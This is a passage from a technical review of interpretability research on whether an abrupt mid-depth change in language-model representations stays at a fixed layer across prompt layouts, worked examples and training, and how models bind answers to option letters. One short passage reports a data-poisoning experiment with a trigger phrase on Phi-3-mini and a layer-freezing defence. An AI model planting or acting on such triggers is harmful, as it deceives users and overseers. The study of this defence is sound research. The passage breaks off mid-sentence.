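Qwen3-8B fits the claim well. Its isotropy falls by at least 0.11 in all 36 conditions outside MMLU-Pro, and by at least 0.37 on ARC-Easy. In the block and compact layouts, the other models' isotropy also falls in every condition outside MMLU-Pro, though some of the drops are tiny. Across all models and layouts, excluding MMLU-Pro, isotropy falls by 0.10 or more in at least 134 of 180 conditions, which a peculiarity of one layout would not explain.

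The inline layout is the exception. Outside MMLU-Pro, the four models other than Qwen3-8B have 12 conditions that use this layout without worked examples. Isotropy rises or stays level in eight of these and falls by at most 0.06 in the other four. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are 4 to 8 points less accurate than with the block layout, but the drop in isotropy disappears entirely. These models can evidently answer most questions correctly without a fall in isotropy at the chosen pair.

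The only other rises outside MMLU-Pro occur in Qwen2.5-3B with the delimited layout, again without examples. They are weaker evidence because the model also answers much worse in that setting.

Even blank lines affect the size of the drop. On OpenBookQA without examples, changing the whitespace from the block layout to the compact one roughly doubles the drop in Llama-3.1-8B, from −0.21 to −0.41, and removes most of it in Qwen2.5-3B, from −0.26 to −0.08. Accuracy changes little, rising by 3.1 points in Llama and 1.2 points in Qwen.

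On MMLU-Pro, the drop in isotropy is almost entirely absent. Isotropy rises or stays level in 57 of the 60 conditions and falls by at most 0.04 in the other three. Low accuracy doesn't fully explain this. Without examples, Qwen3-8B answers about 48% of the questions correctly, while guessing among seven options would give 14%. Its clusters on OpenBookQA also mostly matched the answers it gave, whether or not they were correct, so its MMLU-Pro prompts should have formed clusters too if it had selected an answer letter by layer 24. Seven clusters would spread over more directions than four, which would make the drop smaller, but it is unclear whether this could eliminate it.

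### What could explain the missing drops

The drop may have moved to another layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hard decision layer came five layers later on graduate-level questions than on the other sets, which gives this some support. A similar delay would explain the MMLU-Pro results. Coskun and colleagues also cite a finding that models resolve the answer in later layers when unusual symbols label the options. Their table cannot confirm a delay, because it covers only the fixed pair.

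In the inline layout, the drop may instead have moved to another token. This layout writes the options as "(A) iron, (B) mercury" and ends with "The answer is", so the natural next token is an opening bracket, followed by the letter. Coskun and colleagues pick the most probable of the answer letters, so a model can score 85% even if a bracket is far more probable than any letter. If the vector at "is" mainly encodes a bracket for every question, it need not separate the questions by letter in the middle layers. Worked examples that show a letter straight after "is" would remove the ambiguity about the next token, and on ARC-Easy two examples are enough to bring the drop back in all five models.

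This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by adding the bracket to the end of the prompt and recording the vector there. If the drop returned, that would support the view that the transition happens where the model is about to output an answer letter. It would also mean that the transition depends on the prompt, so calling it "intrinsic" would be misleading.

Averaging makes these possibilities hard to see. For Qwen2.5-3B on ARC-Easy without examples, the average change over the four layouts is −0.14, which looks like a moderate drop even though isotropy rises in two of them. An average can also hide a sharp change. If half the prompts changed sharply at layer 20 and the other half at layer 24, the averaged profile would show two modest steps. The same problem exists within a single condition, since each IsoScore is computed over more than 5,000 prompts.

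### What the layouts have in common

All four layouts use the same English wording for the question and options, and list the options in the same order, labelled A, B, C and so on. None uses a chat template, the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's in most deployed systems. The model always has to choose from a short list, and Coskun and colleagues name open-ended answers as a critical next step.

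These omissions limit the claim about prompts more than the number of conditions suggests. Block and compact prompts contain the same words, so half the layouts differ only in whitespace. Reordering the options would be a much harder test because the same answer would then have a different letter.

Liu and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the transition's location is fixed. They compared CKA heatmaps and found that the pattern changed with the model but not with the dataset. They call the layers where CKA changes an intrinsic property of the model. But testing a new dataset in the same prompt format doesn't show whether the location would stay fixed if the format changed.

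### What happens under paraphrase

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) report that paraphrasing the prompts gave nearly the same layer profile, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, to give bad medical advice, then used CKA to compare the original and fine-tuned models at each layer on 150 prompts. The two models differed mainly in the last three layers, most of all in the third from last. The paper mainly argues for new standards in explaining how models change, and it describes its experiments as illustrative, though the code is public.

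The experiment therefore compares the same layer in two models rather than neighbouring layers in one model. The profile from one of these comparisons could be stable under paraphrase even if the profile from the other was not.

A correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence about location than it seems. For example, a hypothetical divergence profile might be 0 in the first 21 layers and 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in the last three. Swapping the 1.0 and the 0.9 moves the layer with the greatest divergence by one, but the correlation between the original and swapped profiles is still above 0.99. Testing location requires comparing the detected layers themselves.

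Ciaperoni and colleagues also found that the layer of greatest divergence could depend heavily on the version of CKA. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was the last layer under ordinary linear CKA, but layer 13 of 32 under a version that first gives every coordinate the same variance. A few very large coordinates dominated the ordinary version, which Coskun and colleagues use. Their dip in CKA coincides with changes in other measures, so such coordinates are unlikely to be its only cause. A test of location should still report both versions.

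*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) tests paraphrases in one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. The same stories produce different representations when the prompt asks about their emotion instead of their topic. The paper fits transformations that describe this difference and checks them against three rewordings of the question "What emotion does this text express?" At most layers, the difference was largely the same for all the wordings. This makes it less likely that small changes of wording rearrange the geometry of the representations, but the analysis does not locate a transition.

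### Circuits change more than their location suggests

Research on circuits examines more closely whether a model does the same thing when the prompt changes. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences from a subject–verb agreement task, written in different templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

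*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found much more stability than Wu and colleagues did. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Average overlap was 0.80 when the prompts were paraphrased but 0.56 when the original prompts were resampled with replacement, so the random choice of prompts changed the circuits more than rewording did. One likely reason for the difference from Wu and colleagues is that Méloux and colleagues found one circuit for a whole set of prompts, where differences between individual prompts can average out.

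The computation that feeds a component can change even when the component stays in the same place. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the circuits differed with the order of the names but hardly at all with the wording. The wording mattered more in Pythia-160M.

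GPT-2 small uses the same attention head, in a single layer, to move the correct name to the output in both name orders, but the information that reaches this head differs. When the correct name comes second, earlier components mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, they use more general cues about sentence structure. An analysis that recorded only the layer of the last step would find the same layer in both orders and miss this difference. Franco and colleagues found something similar in mGPT across four languages. The components were largely the same, but some of the information passing between them was specific to the language.

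Circuits that differ in structure can also share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted differed in structure according to token frequency, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. To check their method, they trained small transformers that used different components for two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

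The location of the isotropy cliff and the mechanism behind it therefore need separate evidence. The drop could stay at layer 24 in every layout while the model reached its answer in different ways, or it could move to layer 26 in one layout because the model was doing the same thing two layers later.

### A stronger test of location

A better test would find the layer separately for each prompt. It could proceed as follows.

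1. Write the same questions in many versions, changing one feature at a time: layout, wording, answer symbols, option order, language and chat template. Record the vector at the token just before the answer symbol, adding an opening bracket where the layout calls for one.

2. Choose a score that exists for a single prompt. Isotropy does not, because it needs many prompts. Using all the tokens of one prompt would measure something else. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shuffling the tokens makes the peak in dimension less prominent across a dataset but more prominent within a prompt. A suitable score would be a relative of the silhouette score that uses distances to group averages:

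$$s_\ell = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{own}}$ is the distance at layer $\ell$ from a question's vector to the average vector of the other questions in the same version that the model answers the same way, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the nearest average for a different answer. The score is near 0 until the groups separate, then rises.

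3. Fix the detection rule before looking at the results. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses a standard change-point method to find abrupt changes across training, and the same method can be applied across layers. For every possible split after layer $\tau$, calculate

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{\ell \le \tau} (s_\ell - \bar s_{\text{before}})^2 + \sum_{\ell > \tau} (s_\ell - \bar s_{\text{after}})^2$$

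   where the two barred terms are the average scores on each side of the split. The best split is the one with the lowest $C$. It counts only if it improves on having no split by more than a penalty set in advance on separate questions. A steady slope could also pass this test, so the rule should require that the single step after $\tau$ account for at least half of the total rise.

4. For each question, compare the detected layers across versions, and report how often the rule finds no transition. To connect the result to the isotropy cliff, repeat the search on isotropy profiles from random batches of prompts, separately for each version. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples for circuits, which would be a sensible number here too.

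5. Compare the spread of layers with two baselines. One is the spread between batches of different questions in the same version, which shows how much the estimate moves when the format stays the same. The other is chance: two layers drawn at random from the 36 in Qwen3-8B are 12 apart on average.

Doing better than chance is a weak test of whether the transition stays in place. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits found in GPT-2 small under different analytic choices, including different prompts, had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Yet their functional agreement was only 0.01 on a standard measure where 0 is chance. How much the transition layer can acceptably shift should depend on the intended use. A shift of three layers would be far better than chance, but it could still cause a probe to fail if the probe reads the answer one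 layer after the expected transition.

This test would not require new prompts for the four existing layouts, because Coskun and colleagues collected the last-token vector at every layer. The inline prompts without examples are the most useful starting point. If the rule finds a transition at a later layer in these prompts, then the transition's location is not fixed, but the layouts could still share a common operation. If it finds no transition at any layer, even with the bracket added, then these models can choose an answer without an abrupt change.

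## Does it survive a change of examples, dataset or training?

Worked examples, new questions and further training can affect a model more than a new layout does. In the most direct comparison, adding examples or fine-tuning preserved an abrupt change near the middle of Llama-3-8B but altered which prompts the model grouped together on either side of it. Studies of other datasets and of reinforcement learning mostly found that the transition layers stay in the same place, but few measured the token just before an answer letter, where the isotropy cliff occurs.

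### Worked examples and fine-tuning in one model

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of few-shot prompting and fine-tuning in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3-8B 9,181 questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with zero, one, two or five worked examples. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on 1,439 other MMLU questions, aiming to match the original's accuracy with five examples. At each layer, they recorded the last token's representation just after the normalisation step at the start of the layer.

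Their clustering method looks for peaks in the density of the cloud of prompts. The density around prompt $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N V_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball just large enough to reach the prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$. The volume depends on the number of dimensions, so they first estimated the intrinsic dimension. Each density peak, with the prompts around it, forms a cluster. Two peaks merge if the dip between them is shallow enough to be an accident of sampling. The data therefore determine the number of clusters, whereas Coskun and colleagues fixed it at four.

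| Llama-3-8B on MMLU | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.1% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 14 | 16.5 | 21 |
| Layer where it occurs | about 16 | about 16 | about 16 |
| Clusters before the transition | below 40 | 60 to 70 | below 40 |
| Clusters after the transition | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Best match with subjects (ARI) | about 0.25 | 0.82 | about 0.23 |
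| Best match with answers (ARI) | near 0 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |

In all three settings, the intrinsic dimension peaks near layer 16 and falls sharply over the next three layers. The number of clusters drops at about the same depth. Llama-3.1-8B has the same architecture, and its isotropy cliff, between layers 16 and 17, is close to both drops. Doimo and colleagues averaged their main profiles over neighbouring layers, which makes a shift of one layer hard to see.

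The grouping of prompts changes at a stable layer, but what the prompts in each group have in common varies. Examples mainly changed what they shared before this transition, and fine-tuning mainly changed what they shared after it.

With five examples, the early clusters follow the subject of the question. At layer 4, 75 of 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their prompts from a single subject, and related subjects such as medicine and biology lay close together. Without examples, the match between clusters and subjects stayed roughly level until layer 13, while with five it had a single sharp peak at layer 3 or 4. Doimo and colleagues take this as evidence that examples help the model to recognise the topic earlier. Shared text could be a simpler explanation for some of the effect. MMLU supplies only five worked examples per subject, so the five-example prompts on one subject presumably contained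 the same examples in a different order. Prompts that share most of their text would be similar in the early layers even if the model did not represent the subject.

After the transition, the fine-tuned model groups prompts by answer letter. Between layers 20 and 30, a few large clusters hold more than 70% of the prompts, and within them the most common letter accounts for over 90%. Given five examples, the original model is just as accurate, but in its last layers a single cluster of mixed letters holds 70% of the prompts. It must still represent the answers, since it gets 65% of them right. Doimo and colleagues point out that prompts can lie on the correct side of a decision boundary without forming a separate dense group.

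They expect tighter clusters when a model is more confident. The fine-tuned copy scored 94.8% on its training questions and 64.8% on new ones, so it may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The exact ARI against answers also depends on how readily the method merges peaks. Changing the merging threshold by 2.1 shifted this score by about 0.3, which is more than the fine-tuned model's score.

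These results may help explain why the isotropy cliff is almost absent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of this exam. If a model can answer hard questions without forming dense groups by letter, its isotropy need not fall much when it settles on an answer.

### Other models and other questions

Examples and fine-tuning differ less in a larger model. In Llama-3-70B, the clusters match the answers with an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40 when the prompt contains examples, and about 0.45 after fine-tuning. Without examples, the ARI falls from 0.3 to 0.05 through the later layers, even though the model answers 75.0% of the questions correctly.

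Llama-2-7B had no peak in intrinsic dimension. It was the least accurate of the six models, at 37.5% without examples and 45.9% with five. The number of clusters and the other measures still changed around mid-depth, as they did in the other models. If a peak in dimension were the only criterion, we would conclude that this model has no transition.

Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 6,700 questions from science and mathematics collections and a school reading test. The dimension in Llama-3-8B peaked at layers 15 to 16, essentially where it had on MMLU. Fine-tuning again improved the match with answers after layer 17, though only to about 0.15. Each question still had four options, so the repeat did not test a new task.

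### How a prompt can move the cloud without changing its shape

A new instruction can alter every vector and still leave the measured geometry unchanged. The transformations fitted in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* quantify this. Each is a rule that turns a text's last-token vector $x$ under one prompt into its counterpart under another, tested on texts left out of the fitting. The rules become steadily more flexible:

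| Rule | Formula | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + b$ | Move the whole cloud |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $b + c(x-a)Q$ | Also turn, reflect or resize it |
| Axis scaling | $b + (x-a)QD$ | Also stretch each axis separately |
| Affine | $b + (x-a)M$ | Also mix the coordinates in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | a small neural network | Also bend the cloud |

The first two rules leave its shape intact. If the cloud has covariance $\Sigma$, rotating and resizing it gives

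$$\Sigma' = c^2 Q^\top \Sigma Q$$

which multiplies every variance $\lambda_i$ by the same $c^2$. The factor cancels in the participation ratio, so IsoScore doesn't change. Nearest-neighbour purity and the silhouette score don't change either, because all distances grow or shrink by the same proportion.

In the three language models and three vision-language models tested, a constant shift (translation) explained the largest share of the difference between prompts. It dominated in the early layers and stayed substantial throughout. Mixing coordinates added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis scaling and nonlinear changes added least. A prompt's effect on the geometry also varies between models. OPT-2.7B depended less on translation in its early layers than Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B did, and more on rotation, scaling and nonlinear changes.

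A transition that looks the same under two prompts is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because translation does not change isotropy or CKA, and translation is the largest part of the prompt's effect. Pooling representations from two prompt formats would create the opposite problem, because the shift between them would become a direction of high variance and lower the IsoScore. Coskun and colleagues avoided this by computing isotropy separately for each format.

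The smaller, shape-changing part of the effect matters for the task. The paper tested this by replacing the vector at one layer with its transformed version and letting the model continue. Translation alone moved the output considerably towards the new task, but only the affine and nonlinear rules came close to reproducing the new grouping of texts. They also brought the answers closer to those the second prompt would have produced. All these prompts were instructions without worked examples. The proportions may not hold for few-shot prompts, which changed the geometry through different mechanisms in work the paper cites by Kirsanov and colleagues (2025).

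### What "intrinsic" means after training

Liu and colleagues looked for the layers that fine-tuning affects most, and asked whether one could predict them before fine-tuning began. For each layer they averaged its CKA with the two layers on either side:

$$\delta_\ell = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathrm{CKA}_{\ell,\ell-2} + \mathrm{CKA}_{\ell,\ell-1} + \mathrm{CKA}_{\ell,\ell+1} + \mathrm{CKA}_{\ell,\ell+2}\right)$$

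In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the main dip in this average fell between layers 8 and 14 on all five datasets, which covered general instructions, mathematics and questions with fixed answers. The dip is broad rather than sharp, partly because the average blurs anything confined to one layer.

They then fine-tuned each model and replaced five neighbouring layers with the original ones. If this greatly increased test error, those layers had learned something important. The ranking of layers was similar across fine-tuning datasets, with average correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 in five chat or instruction-tuned models.

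The CKA profile predicted this ranking well. Across the same five models and five datasets, the rank correlation between $\delta_\ell$ and the error ran from −0.51 to −0.97, so the layers where representations changed fastest were usually the ones fine-tuning relied on most. These correlations may overstate the relationship because both curves are smooth. Neighbouring measurements share four of the five replaced layers, and the CKA values are averages over neighbours. Two smooth curves that each bend once near the middle can correlate strongly even when there are few independent data points.

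The base version of LLaMA-2-7B, before chat training, does not fit the pattern, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.15. It has the same architecture as LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so the architecture cannot explain why the layers with low CKA are the most important in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these layers are "intrinsic to the model's architecture". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the pattern in a given chat model does not depend much on the dataset.

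The exception is limited because it comes from one base model and concerns the link between two profiles. The CKA change could occur at the same layers in the base model, while fine-tuning affected other layers. The exception still counts against assuming that a pattern found in several trained models must come from their shared decoder-only design, which is how Coskun and colleagues describe the isotropy cliff.

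This change also seems to differ in content from the cliff. Liu and colleagues traced the fall in CKA mostly to the second and third strongest directions of variance. When they removed the strongest direction at layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 87% of the answers kept their meaning, though the wording often changed. Removing the top three tended to make the model explain each option. In both examples in their appendix, the model chose the same option even after they removed ten directions. A likely reason is that this chat model starts its answer with words such as "The correct answer is", so the vector before the answer doesn't have to encode a letter yet.

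The low-CKA layers are still useful for controlling fine-tuning. In a second poisoning experiment on Phi-3-mini, with a new trigger phrase, freezing the five layers with the largest representational shift cut the attack success rate from 67.7% to 16.3%. Freezing the five with the smallest shift cut it only to 46.7%, so the choice of layers mattered more than with the first trigger.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes the last layers most

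Comparing each layer of a model before and after fine-tuning gives a different result from Liu and colleagues' replacement test. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Doimo and colleagues also found the largest change in the second half of their models.

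These results are compatible with important learning in the middle layers, because a change made there can persist in the residual stream to the end, along with its effects on later layers. This probably doesn't fully explain the results, because in OLMo2-13B the weights also changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. But Zhao and colleagues also tried training only a fifth of OLMo2-7B's layers, located just below or just above the middle depending on which end the numbering starts from. Accuracy on school mathematics was 37.5%, compared with 28% when they trained all the layers by the same method.

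The layers that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones the task depends on. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment, translation and question answering. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the output, then checked the most important connections by patching them. The distribution of important components across layers was largely uncorrelated with how much the layers changed, so a large CKA difference after training is a poor guide to where the model computes its answer.

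The shape of the profile within each model matters more for locating a transition. Zhao and colleagues found that effective rank, another measure of how many directions carry variance, changed across layers in nearly the same way before and after fine-tuning. It levelled off in the middle layers and collapsed in roughly the last 20% of layers. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text, so they could have missed an abrupt change that occurred only at the last token.

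*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) found similar stability in the models' feed-forward networks. A measure of how unevenly dimension is distributed across layers changed by at most 10% in several kinds of later training, but fell by 53% from its peak during the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B. This suggests that pretraining largely determines how uneven the distribution is. Because the measure is a single number for the whole model, it can't show whether the peaks stayed at the same layers.

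### Reinforcement learning changes less, with exceptions

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, appears to change the overall geometry very little. *PRISM* (2026) compared versions of Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H from before and after reinforcement learning. CKA between the two versions of each model exceeded 0.998 at every layer, on encyclopaedia text, web text and mathematics problems.

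That is close enough to limit how far a transition could have moved. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, and a value of 0.998 corresponds to 3.6 degrees. If each layer's table turned by less than that during training, the angle between neighbouring layers could change by at most 7.3 degrees. If one pair of neighbouring layers had a CKA of 0.80 before training and another had 0.99, the first could be no higher than 0.87 afterwards and the second no lower than 0.96, so a dip that deep could not have moved from one pair to the other. The limit applies to vectors averaged over all the tokens in a text, and the last token's vector could behave differently.

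Other evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model's representations less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning kept a similarity of 0.94 to the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs, measured with a variant of CKA based on near neighbours. Supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy changed the representations much more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked individual features, which are directions in the representation that often have a recognisable meaning, through 13 stages of training. The changes were gradual and mostly involved about ten features. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

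Training on one narrow task can rearrange the middle layers much more. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to teach small models noughts and crosses. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the representations of board positions divided most visibly by whose turn it was before training, and by how far the game had progressed afterwards. Simple classifiers could identify both facts perfectly from the middle layer before and after training, so training had changed how prominent each fact was in the representations without adding information about either.

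This rearrangement did not coincide with the model's choice of move. When Nagar and Tan copied the last-token vector from one board to another at layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without copying. Copying it at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The finding is a reason not to identify a decision layer by the size of a geometric change, but it comes from one game, and the measure of visible divisions relies on a two-dimensional map that distorts distances.

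### What moves under each kind of change

| Kind of change | What stays similar | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Mid-depth transition in Llama-3-8B | Subject clusters, height of the dimension peak |
| Questions | Dimension peak in Llama-3-8B, CKA profile in chat models | Match between clusters and answers, size of the isotropy drop |
| Instruction | Much of the cloud's shape | Its position, and the grouping relevant to the task |
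| Supervised fine-tuning | Mid-depth transition in Llama-3-8B, effective-rank profile in OLMo2 and Mistral | Answer clusters, the last layers |
| Reinforcement learning | CKA at every layer in three models | Dominant features after training on a narrow task |
| Model | A change around mid-depth in many models | Its layer, its sharpness, whether dimension peaks |

None of the training studies measured the isotropy cliff in both a base model and its fine-tuned version. Instruction tuning may have left this transition where it was in Llama-3.1-8B. Judging by the model's name, Coskun and colleagues used the base version, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found their hard decision layer, probably the same layer, in an instruction-tuned version. But the two groups used different measures, and measuring isotropy in both versions on the same prompts would be a much better test.

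## What is the model computing when the answer appears?

At the isotropy cliff, the last-token vectors separate into groups by the letter the model will output. The model might compute its answer at that layer, or it might compute the answer at an earlier token and copy it to the last token at that layer. Patching experiments suggest that models evaluate the options as they read them, and that a few attention heads then move the result to the last token. It is unclear whether these heads copy a finished answer or determine the answer by attending to one of the options.

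### Two tasks in one prompt

To answer the question about metals, a model has to identify mercury as the answer and match it to its letter, B. Researchers call this matching step symbol binding.

A model can pick out the text of a correct answer without being able to give its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% when it had to give the letter, barely above guessing, and 32% when scored on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% on the letter and 65% on the text.

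*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model tested could reply with the colour, but some could not pick the letter beside it in a list of options. Olmo 7B learned to pick the letter quite suddenly, between training steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000.

The order of the tokens limits where the model can do each task. In "B: mercury", the vector at the letter B cannot contain the word "mercury", because the word comes later. The model can first combine the letter and the word at "mercury" or at the line break after it. It can first compare all four options at the end of the list, a little before the last token of the prompt.

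Coskun and colleagues recorded only that last token, so they could not have detected a choice made at an earlier one. Their layouts also never shuffle the letters, so B always labels the second option, and the clusters could reflect either the answer's letter or its position.

### A few attention heads bring in the answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the answer letter by patching the last-token vector one layer at a time. They wrote two versions of each question, with the correct option under a different letter in each, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly in both.

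In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the vector from any layer before 24 did not change the answer to the colour questions. Copying it from layer 24 or later switched the answer to the letter from the other version, so the deciding information arrives in layer 24. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a sentence, though layers 22 and 23 had small effects. A single attention head produced most of the change at layer 24.

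The same analysis of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B traced the answer to between one and three layers in each model. The important layers were largely the same across datasets and answer letters, but they differed between models, even those of similar size. They also depended on the number of worked examples. The last few layers of Olmo raised the chosen letter far above every other token in the vocabulary when the prompt had three examples, but not when it had none, although accuracy was similar.

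Most of the difference between the letters' scores came from attention. In Olmo, the feed-forward networks raised the scores of all four letters together, while one to four of the 32 attention heads in a layer favoured particular letters. This is consistent with the last token collecting information from elsewhere in the prompt, because only attention moves information between tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues studied how such heads find the right letter in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. One head in layer 24 attends from the last token to the text of the correct option. Later heads, including one in layer 40, attend from the last token to that option's letter and raise its score. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and reads most from the tokens whose keys match best. Lieberum and colleagues could compress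 the later heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective.

The three dimensions seemed to encode roughly "the Nth item in a list". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version produced only a third to a half of the improvement it should have, so the encoding depends partly on the familiar letters.

### The place in the list may arrive before the letter

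Unusual labels make the naming step easier to see. Wiegreffe and colleagues relabelled the options as Q, Z, R and X, or as O, E, B and P. In the middle layers, Olmo and Qwen gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even when those letters were not among the labels. Olmo switched abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29, and Qwen, which has 28 layers, did so at layer 23. Patching in Olmo also showed the new label taking over only from layer 29.

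Layer 29 was also decisive when they patched from a prompt with lettered options into one with options numbered 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the winning option, and layer 29 the label at that position.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of two-step account directly. Suppose one prompt labels its options A to D and the first is correct, while another labels them J, K, L and M and the third is correct. If researchers copy only the place of the answer from the second prompt into the first, the model should output C. If they copy only the label, it should output L. Mueller and colleagues trained a method to find directions in the residual stream that produce these two effects when copied. On ARC-Easy, at the best layer of Llama-3.1, copying the place gave the predicted output in 84% of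 cases, and copying the label did so in 99%. The model therefore represents the two separately enough that researchers can change one without the other.

Language models may handle other lookups in a similar way. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses sequences that list two pairs of items and then repeat one item, and the model must output its partner. The paper uses separate patching tests for finding the right slot and for fetching the token stored there. In the slot-finding test, the effect was concentrated in two attention heads in a single layer.

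The hard decision layer shows signs of the same division. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal replaced the option letters with ordinary numbers or Roman numerals, and the layer did not move in either of the two models they tested. But in Qwen3-4B, early decoding accuracy with Roman numerals rose from 27% to 57% at that layer and reached 77% by the final layer. With letters, it rose from 31% to 70% and gained only two more points after that. Perhaps the model identifies the position of its answer at the same layer in both cases, but takes longer to retrieve an unfamiliar label.

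This could also explain why clusters form at the cliff in Qwen2.5-3B before early decoding gives the right letter. At that point, the last token may hold only the position of the winning option rather than, as suggested earlier, the letter in a direction that early decoding can't read.

### What the model knows before the last token

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the choice at earlier tokens. They studied Qwen3-8B, which has an isotropy cliff, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of another model that has one. Their prompts list four options, each on its own line, and end with "Answer: (". They trained linear probes on ARC-Easy questions and tested them on held-out questions.

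One probe uses the vector at the line break after an option to predict whether the model will choose that option. Its predictions were poor in the early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed good to the end. The probe also worked on a colour-copying task without retraining, and it perfectly separated correct options from incorrect ones starting at layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen.

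A four-way probe predicts which option the model will choose. At the line break after the last option, the probe was accurate in the middle layers of both models. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy stayed low until later layers and then rose sharply. The model's choice can therefore be predicted from a token before the "Answer: (" cue.

This result leaves open what the probe is reading, because the second option is always B in normal prompts. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters and leaving the options in the same order. The question about metals might become:

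```
(C) iron
(A) mercury
(D) copper
(B) zinc
```

Mercury is still second, but its letter is now A. A probe trained on normal prompts should answer B if it reads the option's place, and A if it reads the letter. Wong and colleagues did not retrain the probe for this test. They scored its predictions once against the letters and once against the places:

| Where the probe reads | Scored against the new letter | Scored against the place in the list |
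|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Accuracy collapses at every layer | Strong in the middle layers |
| "Answer: (" | Rises in late layers, almost to the maximum | Collapses near the point of output |

At the end of the list, the probe can identify which position the model has selected, and near the output it can identify which letter the model will give. This is the clearest evidence that the model selects an option and produces its letter in separate steps, though it comes from two fairly small models and one prompt layout. The model may also never use the information the probe finds.

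### Changing the early signals

To test whether the model uses these signals, Wong and colleagues copied parts of a vector from a clean prompt into an altered one, in which they had swapped either the letters or the contents of two options. They measured how far this restored the score of the original letter:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{altered}}}$$

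Here $s$ is the model's score for the clean prompt's answer letter in each run. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the score completely.

For the signal at each option, they changed only the component along the probe's direction $w$, a vector of length 1:

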